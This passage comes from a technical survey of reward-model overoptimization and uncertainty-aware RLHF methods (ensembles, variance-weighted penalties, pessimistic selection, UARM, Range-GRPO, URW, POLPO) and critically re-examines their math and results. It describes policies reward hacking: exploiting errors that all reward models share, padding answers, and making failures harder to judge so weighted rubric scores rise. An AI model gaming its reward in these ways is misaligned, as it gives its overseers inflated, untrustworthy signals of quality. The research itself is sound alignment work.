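which rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls. A KL penalty didn't raise the corresponding curve for reinforcement learning, although the researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A better method would have to raise it.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles could do that. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and most of the proxies 44 million. To imitate disagreement between annotators, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, with different starting values for the final layer and a different order of examples. The researchers compared three ways of combining the members' scores, which were the average, the lowest score, and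 the average minus λ times the variance.

| Method | Best-of-$n$, up to $n$ = 12,500 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Overoptimized | Needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, at a significant cost in gold reward |
| Average score | Overoptimized when labels were noisy | Did not prevent exploitation of a single bad member |
| Lowest score, or average minus variance | No overoptimization | Less overoptimization without a KL penalty, and none with a penalty of 0.01 |

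In best-of-$n$ sampling, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than a single model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. Single models' scores fall after their peak, so these figures overstate the gain over a single-model run stopped at its peak. A percentage gain also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. The comparison of KL penalties is more useful to a developer because it shows that an ensemble can replace most of a penalty that would otherwise constrain the whole policy.

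Disagreement among the members helps explain the result. In training on noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew by about 2.5 times when the policy maximized the average, but by only about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty of 0.1. The policy that maximized the average had moved towards responses on which the members disagreed.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests an ensemble that uses fewer resources, with three linear heads on one shared model. The proxy had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and the results were averages over three runs. Gold reward fell as usual under ordinary training, and it fell less with the multi-head ensemble. The paper cites Coste and colleagues for the claim that four or five members do no better than three, but Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap between three and four and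 little difference between four and five.

### Errors that every member shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal et al., 2023) reaches a more cautious conclusion. It uses ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and to choose among finished responses. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But policies still learned to exploit errors that all the members made.

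Simple arithmetic shows how limited an ensemble's view can be. Suppose each member's error has variance $s^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error of an average over $k$ members then has variance

$$s^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big),$$

while the members' scores differ from one another with a variance of only $s^2(1-\rho)$. At ρ = 0.9 and $k$ = 5, the average has a typical error of about 0.96$s$, but the spread between members is about 0.32$s$. The disagreement reveals a third of the error, and adding members barely helps. If every member gives padded answers between 2.8 and 3.2 points too much, the lowest score still gives them 2.8 points too much.

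Noise that is independent of quality can't fully explain overoptimization either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that if the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy reward still raises the expected gold reward, but by less than the proxy reward. For the gold reward to fall, there must be a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become more unusual. An ensemble can help with such an error only when the error differs between its members.

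Experiments with a gold model may miss errors that it shares with the reward models. If the gold model also overrates padding, more padding registers as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members share errors, so it is unclear how much of the protection measured by Coste and colleagues would remain with human judges.

### Variance-aware alignment

An ordinary KL penalty holds a policy back equally for every response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, instead weight it by the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of the estimated reward $\hat r(x,y)$, so that the policy moves less where the estimate is unreliable. Their training objective is

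$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but it does change the solution given in the paper, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and have the same estimated reward $\hat r$, with variances $\sigma^2$ of 1 and 4, and β = 1. The formula gives the more certain response a probability of 82% if $\hat r$ is 2 and 18% if it is −2.

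The formula omits a number $\nu(x)$ that must be subtracted from every reward *before* dividing by the variance, so that the probabilities sum to one. With this term included, the more certain response gets 74% whatever the constant. The experiments optimized the objective directly, so the mistake doesn't necessarily affect them, but a developer who implements the formula would bring back the problem that the reference was meant to solve.

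Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with an ordinary one in each of seven settings. For GPT-2, they used ten reward models to estimate the average and variance of the reward, and a separate, larger reward model to measure the result. In the other settings, they simulated a diverse population by having a language model give each text a range of rewards between 1 and 100. They trained on random points from the range and treated the midpoint as the true reward.

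| Policy | Source of rewards | Mean reward, ordinary | Mean reward, weighted | Runs worse than the reference, ordinary | Runs worse than the reference, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble | 0.31 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 | 29.25 | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 | 33.06 | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 18% | 6% |
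| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 | 28.36 | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 | 32.13 | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 29% | 24% |

The mean rewards did not differ significantly, but the weighted penalty made results much more consistent from run to run, so fewer policies ended up worse than the reference. Banerjee and colleagues report that all seven reductions in this risk are significant. But with 80 runs per method, the usual test for two proportions gives p-values of about 0.2 for the three smallest reductions (one from 48% to 41% and two from 29% to 24%), while the other four remain significant.

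A stronger penalty might explain part of the benefit. The ordinary method gives each response a weight of 1, but here a response with a range 20 points wide gets a weight of 33, the variance of that range. A fairer baseline would apply a uniform penalty of the same average strength.

The policies also changed little. If results were roughly normally distributed across runs, the figures imply that training with the prompted rewards raised the mean by at most about 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. The experiments show that weighting can make modest training more reliable, but they used far less optimization than it usually takes for gold rewards to begin to fall.

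### Pessimistic best-of-N

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use a lower confidence bound to choose among $N$ finished responses. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, for a prompt $s$ and response $a$. They estimate θ together with a second model of how reliable each annotator is. The rule picks the response with the highest value of

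$$\hat\theta^\top\phi(s,a) - q\sqrt{\frac{\phi(s,a)^\top S\,\phi(s,a)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $S$ measures the uncertainty in θ, and $q$ depends on the confidence level. They prove that this bound equals the lowest reward that any θ in an ellipsoid around the estimate gives the response. A lower confidence bound is thus also a worst case over a reward set, taken separately for each response.

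Their main theorem is that, with high probability, the chosen response falls short of the best candidate by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$ on average over prompts, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the bound. The constant depends on how well the data cover the *best* responses. Poor data about bad responses do little harm, because a bad response with little data has a low worst-case reward and is unlikely to be chosen.

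The proof assumes that the feature differences between compared responses vary in every direction. This excludes any feature that depends only on the prompt, because it cancels in every comparison. In practice, some features probably depend almost entirely on the prompt, and these make the pessimistic penalty less effective. Suppose the prompt contributes an independent standard error of 10 to every reward, while two responses have their own standard errors of 0.1 and 0.5. Their total standard errors are 10.0005 and 10.0125, so the penalty is nearly the same for both. Bounding the difference between each response's reward and that of a reference response would remove the shared error.

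Liu, Lu and Sun trained the reward on 42,306 comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators. They generated 128 answers to each of 805 prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and took gold scores from a separate reward model. They also combined pessimism with existing penalties on the KL divergence or Wasserstein distance from the reference policy. The table shows average gold scores.

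| $N$ | No penalty | No penalty, pessimistic | KL | KL, pessimistic | Wasserstein | Wasserstein, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 232.7 | 237.5 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 246.5 | 246.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 234.6 | 234.1 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 220.5 | 221.3 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 214.0 | 212.8 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

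Pessimism scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, counting a further version that favours longer answers. The comparisons reuse the same prompts and answers, so they are far from independent, and most of the margins are below 2%. Pessimism alone beat the plain KL penalty at every $N$, but so did using neither pessimism nor the KL penalty. Adding the Wasserstein penalty to the unpenalized method raised the score by 64 to 134 points, while adding pessimism raised it by at most 6.

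Pessimism also didn't slow overoptimization. Between $N$ = 40 and $N$ = 128, the gold score fell by 50 points both with and without it. More candidates can only improve the best one available, so the theorem doesn't predict this fall. It probably happened because the gold reward lies outside the set. The gold reward comes from a separately trained model and needn't be a weighted sum of the features that Liu, Lu and Sun used. It also needn't match their annotators' preferences, and part of the fall may reflect that disagreement.

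### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. The agent averages over uncertainty that it can express as probabilities and applies maximin to Knightian uncertainty, for which it has no basis for assigning probabilities. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this type and tested it on small problems without language models.

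In the main experiment, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents assumed a probability of either 99% or 1%. The table shows results for agents that always picked the arm they currently rated higher.

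| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong assumption and exactly as well as one with a correct assumption. When almost all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times as high, because it kept choosing the arm with the lower reward. The regret figures imply that a wrong choice adds 0.4 to regret in a safe world and 9.6 in a risky one. Avoiding the arm that gives more reward in safe worlds therefore lowers average regret when more than 4% of worlds are risky. An agent that doesn't estimate this share can't tell whether it is above 4%.

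In another test, the first arm's chance of paying out could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second's anything from 0.4 to 0.8, with new values at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, and would keep choosing it however often the first arm paid more. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The agents that did worse had put all their probability on a single pair of values.

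In both experiments, the agent's set of hypotheses included the true one. The results show the benefit of not having to choose between them, but the experiments don't test what happens when they are all wrong, which is the problem that originally motivated the theory.

### How large the set should be

Using the lowest score in an ensemble makes a method more conservative with every added member, even when the evidence stays the same. If members' scores for a response are independent and normally distributed, the lowest is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with 5 members, 1.9 with 20, and 2.5 with 100. A developer who adds members to get a better estimate would also get a more conservative policy, perhaps without meaning to. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation from the mean avoids this problem, because the standard deviation stabilizes as the ensemble grows.

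A larger set of reward functions is more likely to contain the true reward but leaves the policy fewer ways to improve. With the reference-based objective, a single function that ranks the reference's responses above all others is enough to stop training. If the set doesn't contain the true reward, a policy that should be at least as good as the reference may be worse by up to 2ε, where ε is the largest difference on any response between the true reward and the nearest function in the set. An ensemble can't be used to estimate ε, because ε includes errors that all its members share.

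New judgements can show when ε has become large. Suppose every member of the set gives the trained policy's responses an 80% to 95% chance of beating the reference's, but judges choose them in only 60% of 200 new comparisons. The standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the set probably no longer contains the true reward. The comparisons have to use the trained policy's responses, because the members may still predict judgements of older responses well.

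## Weighting policy updates by the width of reward intervals

The worst-case rules in the previous section count uncertainty against a response. Two methods from 2026 instead reduce a response's influence on training when its reward interval is wide, whether its score is high or low. The policy therefore still moves towards a response with a high but unreliable score, only more slowly.

### UARM gives each response its own weight

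Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method called UARM that adjusts GRPO's advantages one response at a time:

1. Train a reward model on rated responses to predict several quantiles of the rating. The 90% quantile, for example, is the value that the rating should stay below 90% of the time. The loss for that quantile charges nine times as much for predicting too low as for predicting too high. The median serves as the score $r_i$.
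2. Calibrate on held-out ratings. The quantiles divide the scale into gaps that should each contain the same share of ratings. For each held-out response, count how many neighbouring gaps an interval needs to include the actual rating, always using the shortest run of gaps. Let $m$ be the count that is enough for about 90% of these responses.
3. Give each new response the shortest interval that spans $m$ neighbouring gaps.
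4. Convert the width of that interval into a noise variance, $v_i$.
5. Estimate how much of the spread in the group's scores reflects real differences, and shrink each advantage accordingly.

With $V$ for the variance of the group's scores, $\mu$ for their mean and $\bar v$ for the average noise variance, the last two steps are

$$v_i = \Big(\frac{\text{width}_i}{z}\Big)^2, \qquad S = \max(0,\; V - \bar v) + \zeta, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S + v_i}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

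Here $z$ is 1.645 for 90% intervals and ζ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reliability weight, $S/(S+v_i)$, is close to 1 for a narrow interval and close to 0 for a very wide one.

GRPO treats scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 the same as scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03, but UARM distinguishes them. If every interval is 1 point wide, the noise variance is 0.37. The widely spaced scores have a variance of 1.25, so the top response's advantage falls only from 1.34 to 1.13. The closely spaced scores have a variance of about 0.0001, far below the noise, so their advantages fall almost to zero. When all the intervals are equally wide, UARM matches standard GRPO only up to a factor that differs from group to group, although Pan and colleagues write that it reduces to GRPO. This factor may be the most useful part of the method.

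*GOPO* (2026) does the opposite and deliberately enlarges small differences by replacing the scores in a group with evenly spaced ranks. This helps if the order of close scores is reliable, but ranks alone can't show whether it is. Like UARM, the technical report *Thomson* (2026) splits the spread of scores into real differences and judge noise, but it compares the two to screen reward functions rather than to weight updates.

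UARM appears to double the standard deviation of the noise when it estimates it from interval width. A 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the full width should be divided by 3.29. Dividing it by 1.645 instead quadruples the estimated variance, so the method subtracts too much noise and discards groups that contain usable differences.

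### The outlier still shifts the mean

Pan and colleagues motivate the method with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a concise answer 8 points and a padded one 20, and the group's mean is 9. GRPO therefore gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded answer +1.66, which is close to the maximum. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) shows that no standardized advantage in a group of $G$ responses can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for four responses.

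UARM shrinks the padded answer's advantage, but it still measures every score from the unweighted mean of 9, which the padded answer's score inflates. Suppose the padded answer's interval is 20 points wide and the others are 1 point wide. The padded answer's advantage falls to about 0.18, as intended, but the good, concise answer is penalized more. Its advantage drops from −0.15 to about −0.37 because UARM divides by $\sqrt S$, which is smaller than the group's full standard deviation.

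A weighted mean would fix this. With the reliability weights from the example, the mean drops from 9 to about 5.5, so the concise answer is above it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) discounts the reward itself, based on both model and annotator uncertainty. Discounting rewards requires a meaningful zero point, which comparisons don't provide. For instance, halving a reward of −4 would raise it to −2.

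### UARM's results stop before policy training

The published experiments test the reward model on three datasets of rated responses. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each method's predictions explain (R²) on the half of the test responses where that method is most confident.

| Dataset | No uncertainty estimate, random half | Best rival method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
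| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest squared error on all three, although its lead on HelpSteer was small (0.387 against 0.396). Each method is scored on a different half of the data, and R² depends on how much the ratings in that half vary, so small differences in R² are weak evidence that one method is better. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across training runs.

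In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim that UARM "reduces reward hacking" and improves alignment after training. They report no policy training that could support this, and they leave broader tests of online training to future work. They also warn that a severe shift in the policy's responses could make the intervals unreliable. Their guarantee for individual responses, as opposed to the average over all responses, holds only in the limit of unlimited data. It also assumes that each response's ratings have a single peak, which would not be true if the judges were polarized.

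### Range-GRPO weights each comparison

Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, point out that a positive weight on a response can change the size of its advantage but never its sign. They therefore weight pairs of responses. If response $i$ has an interval with midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$, then

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\lambda}{h_i + h_j + \lambda}, \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i} \omega_{ij}\,(c_i - c_j).$$

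Each response gains from comparisons with lower-scoring responses and loses from comparisons with higher-scoring ones, and a comparison counts for less when either interval is wide. The constant λ sets how quickly the weight falls as the intervals widen. When every interval has zero width, every weight is 1 and the sum becomes $c_i$ minus the group's mean, which is the advantage in Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation.

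The paper illustrates this with three responses and λ = 1. The true advantages come from assumed rewards of 0.54 for X, 0.56 for Y and 0.40 for Z.

| Response | Interval | Midpoint | Dr. GRPO on midpoints | Range-GRPO | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 to 1.00 | 0.65 | +0.1133 | +0.0821 | +0.04 |
| Y | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.53 | −0.0067 | +0.0025 | +0.06 |
| Z | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.43 | −0.1067 | −0.0846 | −0.10 |

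Y trails X by 0.12 and leads Z by 0.10, so its midpoint is slightly below the mean. X's wide interval reduces the weight of the comparison between X and Y to 0.7246, while the comparison between Y and Z keeps a weight of 0.9434. Y's advantage is then

$$\tfrac13\big(0.7246 \times (-0.12) + 0.9434 \times 0.10\big) \approx +0.0025.$$

The sign is now right, but the change is small. X, whose score is the least reliable, still gets an advantage more than 30 times as large as Y's, although Y is the better response. Lee and colleagues give a second case from their training logs, in which a correct answer's midpoint (0.7384) is just below the group mean (0.7402). Its advantage goes from about −0.002 to +0.003, while other correct answers in the group get about +0.09.

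With λ = 1, a response's sign can reverse only near the middle of its group. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so two half-widths add up to at most 1 and every weight is at least one half. The sign can therefore reverse only if the response's total lead over weaker responses and its total shortfall against stronger ones are within a factor of two of each other.

Pairwise weights also aren't the only way to allow reversals. If each response has a weight $w_i$ and the mean is weighted too, then

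$$w_i(r_i - \mu_w) = \sum_j \frac{w_i w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,(r_i - r_j), \qquad \mu_w = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

which is already a sum of weighted comparisons. In the example, weights of $1/(1+h_i)$ put the mean at 0.527, just below Y's 0.53, so Y's advantage becomes positive here as well. Most of the contrast between UARM and Range-GRPO thus comes from UARM's unweighted mean.

### Overlap reduces a comparison's weight but never removes it

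Interval dominance would rank Y above Z in the example and leave X unranked against both. Range-GRPO counts X as better than both, with a weight of 0.72. The weight depends only on the widths of the intervals, not on whether they overlap. Intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1 don't overlap, yet their comparison gets a weight of 0.71, slightly less than that of X and Y, which do overlap.

Like interval dominance, the formula can't account for uncertainty that two responses share. In the short-story example, if nobody knows how much bluntness is worth, A might have an interval from 0.20 to 0.80 and A+ one from 0.25 to 0.85. With λ = 1, the comparison gets a weight of only 0.63, even though the judge is certain that A+ is better.

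### Recalibrating as the policy drifts

Without new labels, Range-GRPO corrects for part of the drift that makes conformal intervals unreliable during training. In the main experiments, a frozen language model judge gives each response five marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. Three concern the response itself, for example whether the judge could verify the answer. The other two record how many of the group's eight responses gave the same answer. A small scoring model uses these marks to predict whether the response is correct, and its errors on labelled responses determine the margins of the intervals.

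Before each update on unlabelled prompts, a classifier learns to distinguish the current policy's marks from the original ones. Its output sets the weight of each old error. Suppose the judge could verify 50% of the original answers but can verify 90% of the current ones. Old errors on verified answers then get a weight of 1.8 (0.9/0.5), and those on unverified answers get 0.2 (0.1/0.5).

This works if a given set of marks means the same thing throughout training, but reward hacking would change what the marks mean. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts as verified, those answers get the same marks as correct ones, and the margins stay narrow. The two agreement marks carry a similar risk, because a policy that settles on one wrong answer makes all eight responses agree.

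Fresh labels would reveal such a change. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates its thresholds at regular intervals by testing the current policy on held-out problems with known answers. It uses the thresholds to decide how many responses to generate for each prompt, not how much to trust a reward. It needed 49% to 70% fewer responses than GRPO with a fixed group size, at about the same accuracy. The method suits mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. With human judges, every recalibration would need a new round of ratings.

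### The word-choice task

In Lee and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-2 small picks one of ten words, and a hidden rule based mainly on word length determines the reward. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model picks the best word, so random guessing would score about 10%. The table shows means and standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Method | What it takes from each interval | Accuracy |
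|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Lower bound | 27.63 ± 2.84 |
| GRPO | Midpoint | 23.97 ± 7.61 |
| GRPO | Upper bound | 24.60 ± 2.71 |
| Dr. GRPO | Lower bound | 30.33 ± 7.68 |
| Dr. GRPO | Midpoint | 31.77 ± 14.11 |
| Dr. GRPO | Upper bound | 29.83 ± 4.84 |
| UARM | Midpoint and width | 20.43 ± 3.61 |
| Range-GRPO | Midpoint and width | 39.40 ± 7.70 |

Range-GRPO leads the best midpoint method by 7.6 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 9. It also had the advantage of more tuning. The researchers tried five values of λ in addition to the learning rates and KL coefficients they tried for every method, and they chose the best settings on the same three seeds.

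Using the lower bound, the simplest kind of pessimism, did slightly worse than using the midpoint under Dr. GRPO and slightly better under GRPO. Neither difference means much, because the task barely tests pessimism. Its procedure gives nearly every response the same margin at a given update, so the widths differ mainly where an interval reaches 0 or 1. Adding or subtracting the same margin doesn't change the differences between scores, so the lower bound, midpoint and upper bound should all produce nearly the same advantages.

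The same fact weakens the main comparison. When all widths are equal, Range-GRPO's weights are equal too, and its advantages are those of Dr. GRPO multiplied by a constant. The widths therefore provided little information about uncertainty that could explain the 7.6-point difference.

UARM's low score may come from its noise formula, which converts an average width of 0.43 to a noise variance of about 0.07. If the policy picked words at random, the true rewards of eight picks would also have an average variance of 0.07, so subtracting the noise variance would leave almost no signal. The conversion for a normal distribution would have given a noise variance of 0.017.

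### The reasoning benchmarks

The second experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics prompts with answers and 1,024 prompts without answers from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. TraPO, the strongest baseline, uses the labelled prompts to select which unlabelled ones to learn from.

| Method | Average on mathematics | Average on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UARM | 39.1 | 50.0 |
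| TraPO | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| Training with all 2,048 answers | 41.9 | 57.8 |

Range-GRPO scored highest among the methods with partial labels on eight of nine benchmarks, and it used 18% fewer generated or scored responses than TraPO. Each configuration was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Settings also affect the results, since changing a single coefficient moved TraPO's averages by 2.6 and 1.2 points. Range-GRPO's lead of 2.1 points in mathematics is within that range, while its lead of 3.7 points elsewhere is more convincing.

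Even if the lead were real, it wouldn't show that the pairwise weights caused it, because Range-GRPO and UARM used different reward estimates and Range-GRPO's learning rate was three times UARM's. The experiments lacked a baseline that trained Dr. GRPO on the midpoints of Range-GRPO's own intervals. The margins depended almost entirely on the predicted score, since the researchers scaled them to be widest at a prediction of 0.5 and narrower towards 0 and 1. A developer could therefore have computed nearly the same weights from the scores alone.

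These benchmarks have checkable answers, so an interval is wide because the scoring model is uncertain whether an answer is right, never because judges disagree or find two answers incomparable. The results therefore don't carry over directly to human preferences. They also don't measure overoptimization well, because the researchers report the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, which would hide a later decline.

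Nobody seems to have replicated Range-GRPO yet. Lee and colleagues used UARM as a baseline in two runs, which provide some of the downstream evidence missing from the original UARM paper. UARM trailed the best alternative in both.

### Weighting the criteria of a rubric

A later paper by largely the same team as UARM, *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger gains from a method called URW. The method starts from a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks as passed or failed. It asks the model about each criterion in six wordings and takes the majority answer. It then measures how far the six answers are from unanimous, and weights the majority answer by the share of labelled calibration judgements that were at least that far from the correct label. If one of the six answers differs, and 20% of calibration judgements were at least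 one sixth away from the correct label, the weight is about 0.2. A unanimous answer gets a weight of 1.

They trained two policies with GRPO on the weighted scores. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

| How the rubric score treats uncertain criteria | Qwen 3 8B | GLM 4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all criteria equally | 61.9% | 30.0% |
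| Drops those beyond a single cutoff | 68.4% | 41.1% |
| Drops those beyond a cutoff that depends on the vote share | 69.8% | 42.4% |
| Weights them continuously (URW) | 76.5% | 48.7% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that giving an uncertain judgement less weight works better than leaving it out. However, the judgements concern single criteria rather than pairs of responses. The results also lack a measure of spread and a correction for length, and the baselines don't include UARM.

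URW has two weaknesses that a policy could exploit. A judgement that is wrong under all six wordings gets full weight, because the guarantee only limits how often a *correct* judgement gets a low weight. A policy can also raise its score by making its failures harder to recognize. Suppose a response clearly passes one criterion and clearly fails another, which gives it a score of 0.5. If the failure were harder to judge, it might get a weight of only 0.2, and the score would rise to 1/1.2, or 0.83. A lower confidence bound would not reward this, because it lowers the score when uncertainty grows.

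## Training a policy on partial orders

Range-GRPO gives unreliable comparisons less weight but never excludes them. A policy can instead learn from a partial order, using a loss that includes only the rankings the evidence supports.

### The probability of a partial order

The Plackett–Luce model gives each complete ranking a probability. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Plackett-Luce Mixtures from Partial Preferences*, define the probability of a partial order $R$ by adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it:

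$$P(R) = \sum_{\tau \in L(R)} P_{\text{PL}}(\tau),$$

where $L(R)$ is the set of those rankings.

In one example, items a, b and c have strengths in the ratio 1:2:3, and the only known comparison ranks a above c. Three of the six complete rankings agree with it.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15 |
| a, c, b | 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10 |
| b, a, c | 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12 |
| Total | 1/4 |

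The total equals the Bradley–Terry probability that a beats c, which is 1/(1 + 3). The strength of b cancels, so training on this comparison does not penalize any placement of b.

The sum soon becomes long, since with eight items and one known comparison, 20,160 rankings agree with the data. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) notes that most earlier work avoided general partial orders because they are hard to handle, and kept to special cases such as pairs and top-ranked lists. Liu, Zhao and colleagues sample the consistent rankings instead of listing them all. They report that their method, with 75% of the information, had a mean squared error only 6% higher than the best method for complete rankings.

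When two comparisons share an item, this probability differs from the product of the two pairwise probabilities. Suppose one response is correct, two are wrong, and all three have equal scores. The correct one comes first with probability 1/3, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities of 1/2 gives 1/4. The product is too low because it treats the comparisons as independent, whereas a response that has beaten one rival in a Plackett–Luce ranking is more likely to have beaten the other too.

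In the short-story example, the judge ranks A+ above A and B+ above B and leaves every other pair open. These two comparisons share no answer, so the probability of the partial order is simply

$$\sigma(s_{A+} - s_A)\,\sigma(s_{B+} - s_B).$$

Training can bring both factors close to 1, whereas labelling the open pairs 0.5 held each of these predictions at 75%. The fitted scores will still put A above or below B, but the loss does not depend on which.

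### From test results to a policy loss

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, use this likelihood to train language models on tasks with several automatic checks, such as the tests for a program. Their method, Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to a prompt and run every check on each of them.
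2. Rank one response above another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, which is Pareto dominance for pass-or-fail results.
3. Use DPO's implicit reward as each response's score, $s$.
4. Update the policy to lower $-\log P(R)$, with the strengths in the Plackett–Luce model set to $e^{s}$.

Suppose three programs have the results below on three tests, where 1 means a pass.

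| Program | Test results | All-pass reward | Pass rate | GRPO advantage from pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | +1.41 |
| Second | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | −0.71 |
| Third | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | −0.71 |

An all-pass reward, given only when a program passes every test, gives the policy no learning signal from these programs. Using the pass rate as the reward does provide a signal, but GRPO then discourages the second program as strongly as the third, even though only the second passes the last test.

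Under Pareto dominance, the first program beats the third and both pairs involving the second stay open. The three consistent rankings have the same form as those in the table for a, b and c, so their total probability is

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}.$$

The second program's score cancels, leaving the ordinary DPO loss for the first program against the third. The second program's probability can still change, because the same network computes the probabilities of all responses.

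POLPO's scores are single numbers, so the trained policy still implies a complete ranking of the three programs, even though the training target is a partial order. The models with several utilities can instead represent two responses as incomparable.

Yamashita and colleagues compute the sum exactly by working through subsets of the responses still to be ranked instead of listing every ranking. A group of eight has at most 256 subsets, and the calculation added less than 0.1% to training time in their coding experiments. The number of subsets can double with each extra response, so their implementation skips any group in which more than 16 responses are linked to one another through open pairs. This limit could exclude many of the groups of 64 used in the original GRPO experiments.

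### A small programming task

Yamashita and colleagues first tested the method on FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise. A correct program returns "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 5, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and the number itself otherwise. The policy was a small table of probabilities rather than a language model. It filled in three branches of a fixed program, choosing a divisor from 2 to 60 and one of the three words for each branch. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate test.

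Only two of about 5.5 million possible programs are correct, and each run sampled 512,000 programs. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% chance of producing a correct program, for three pairs of divisors.

| Loss | Order or reward | 3 and 5 | 3 and 7 | 3 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
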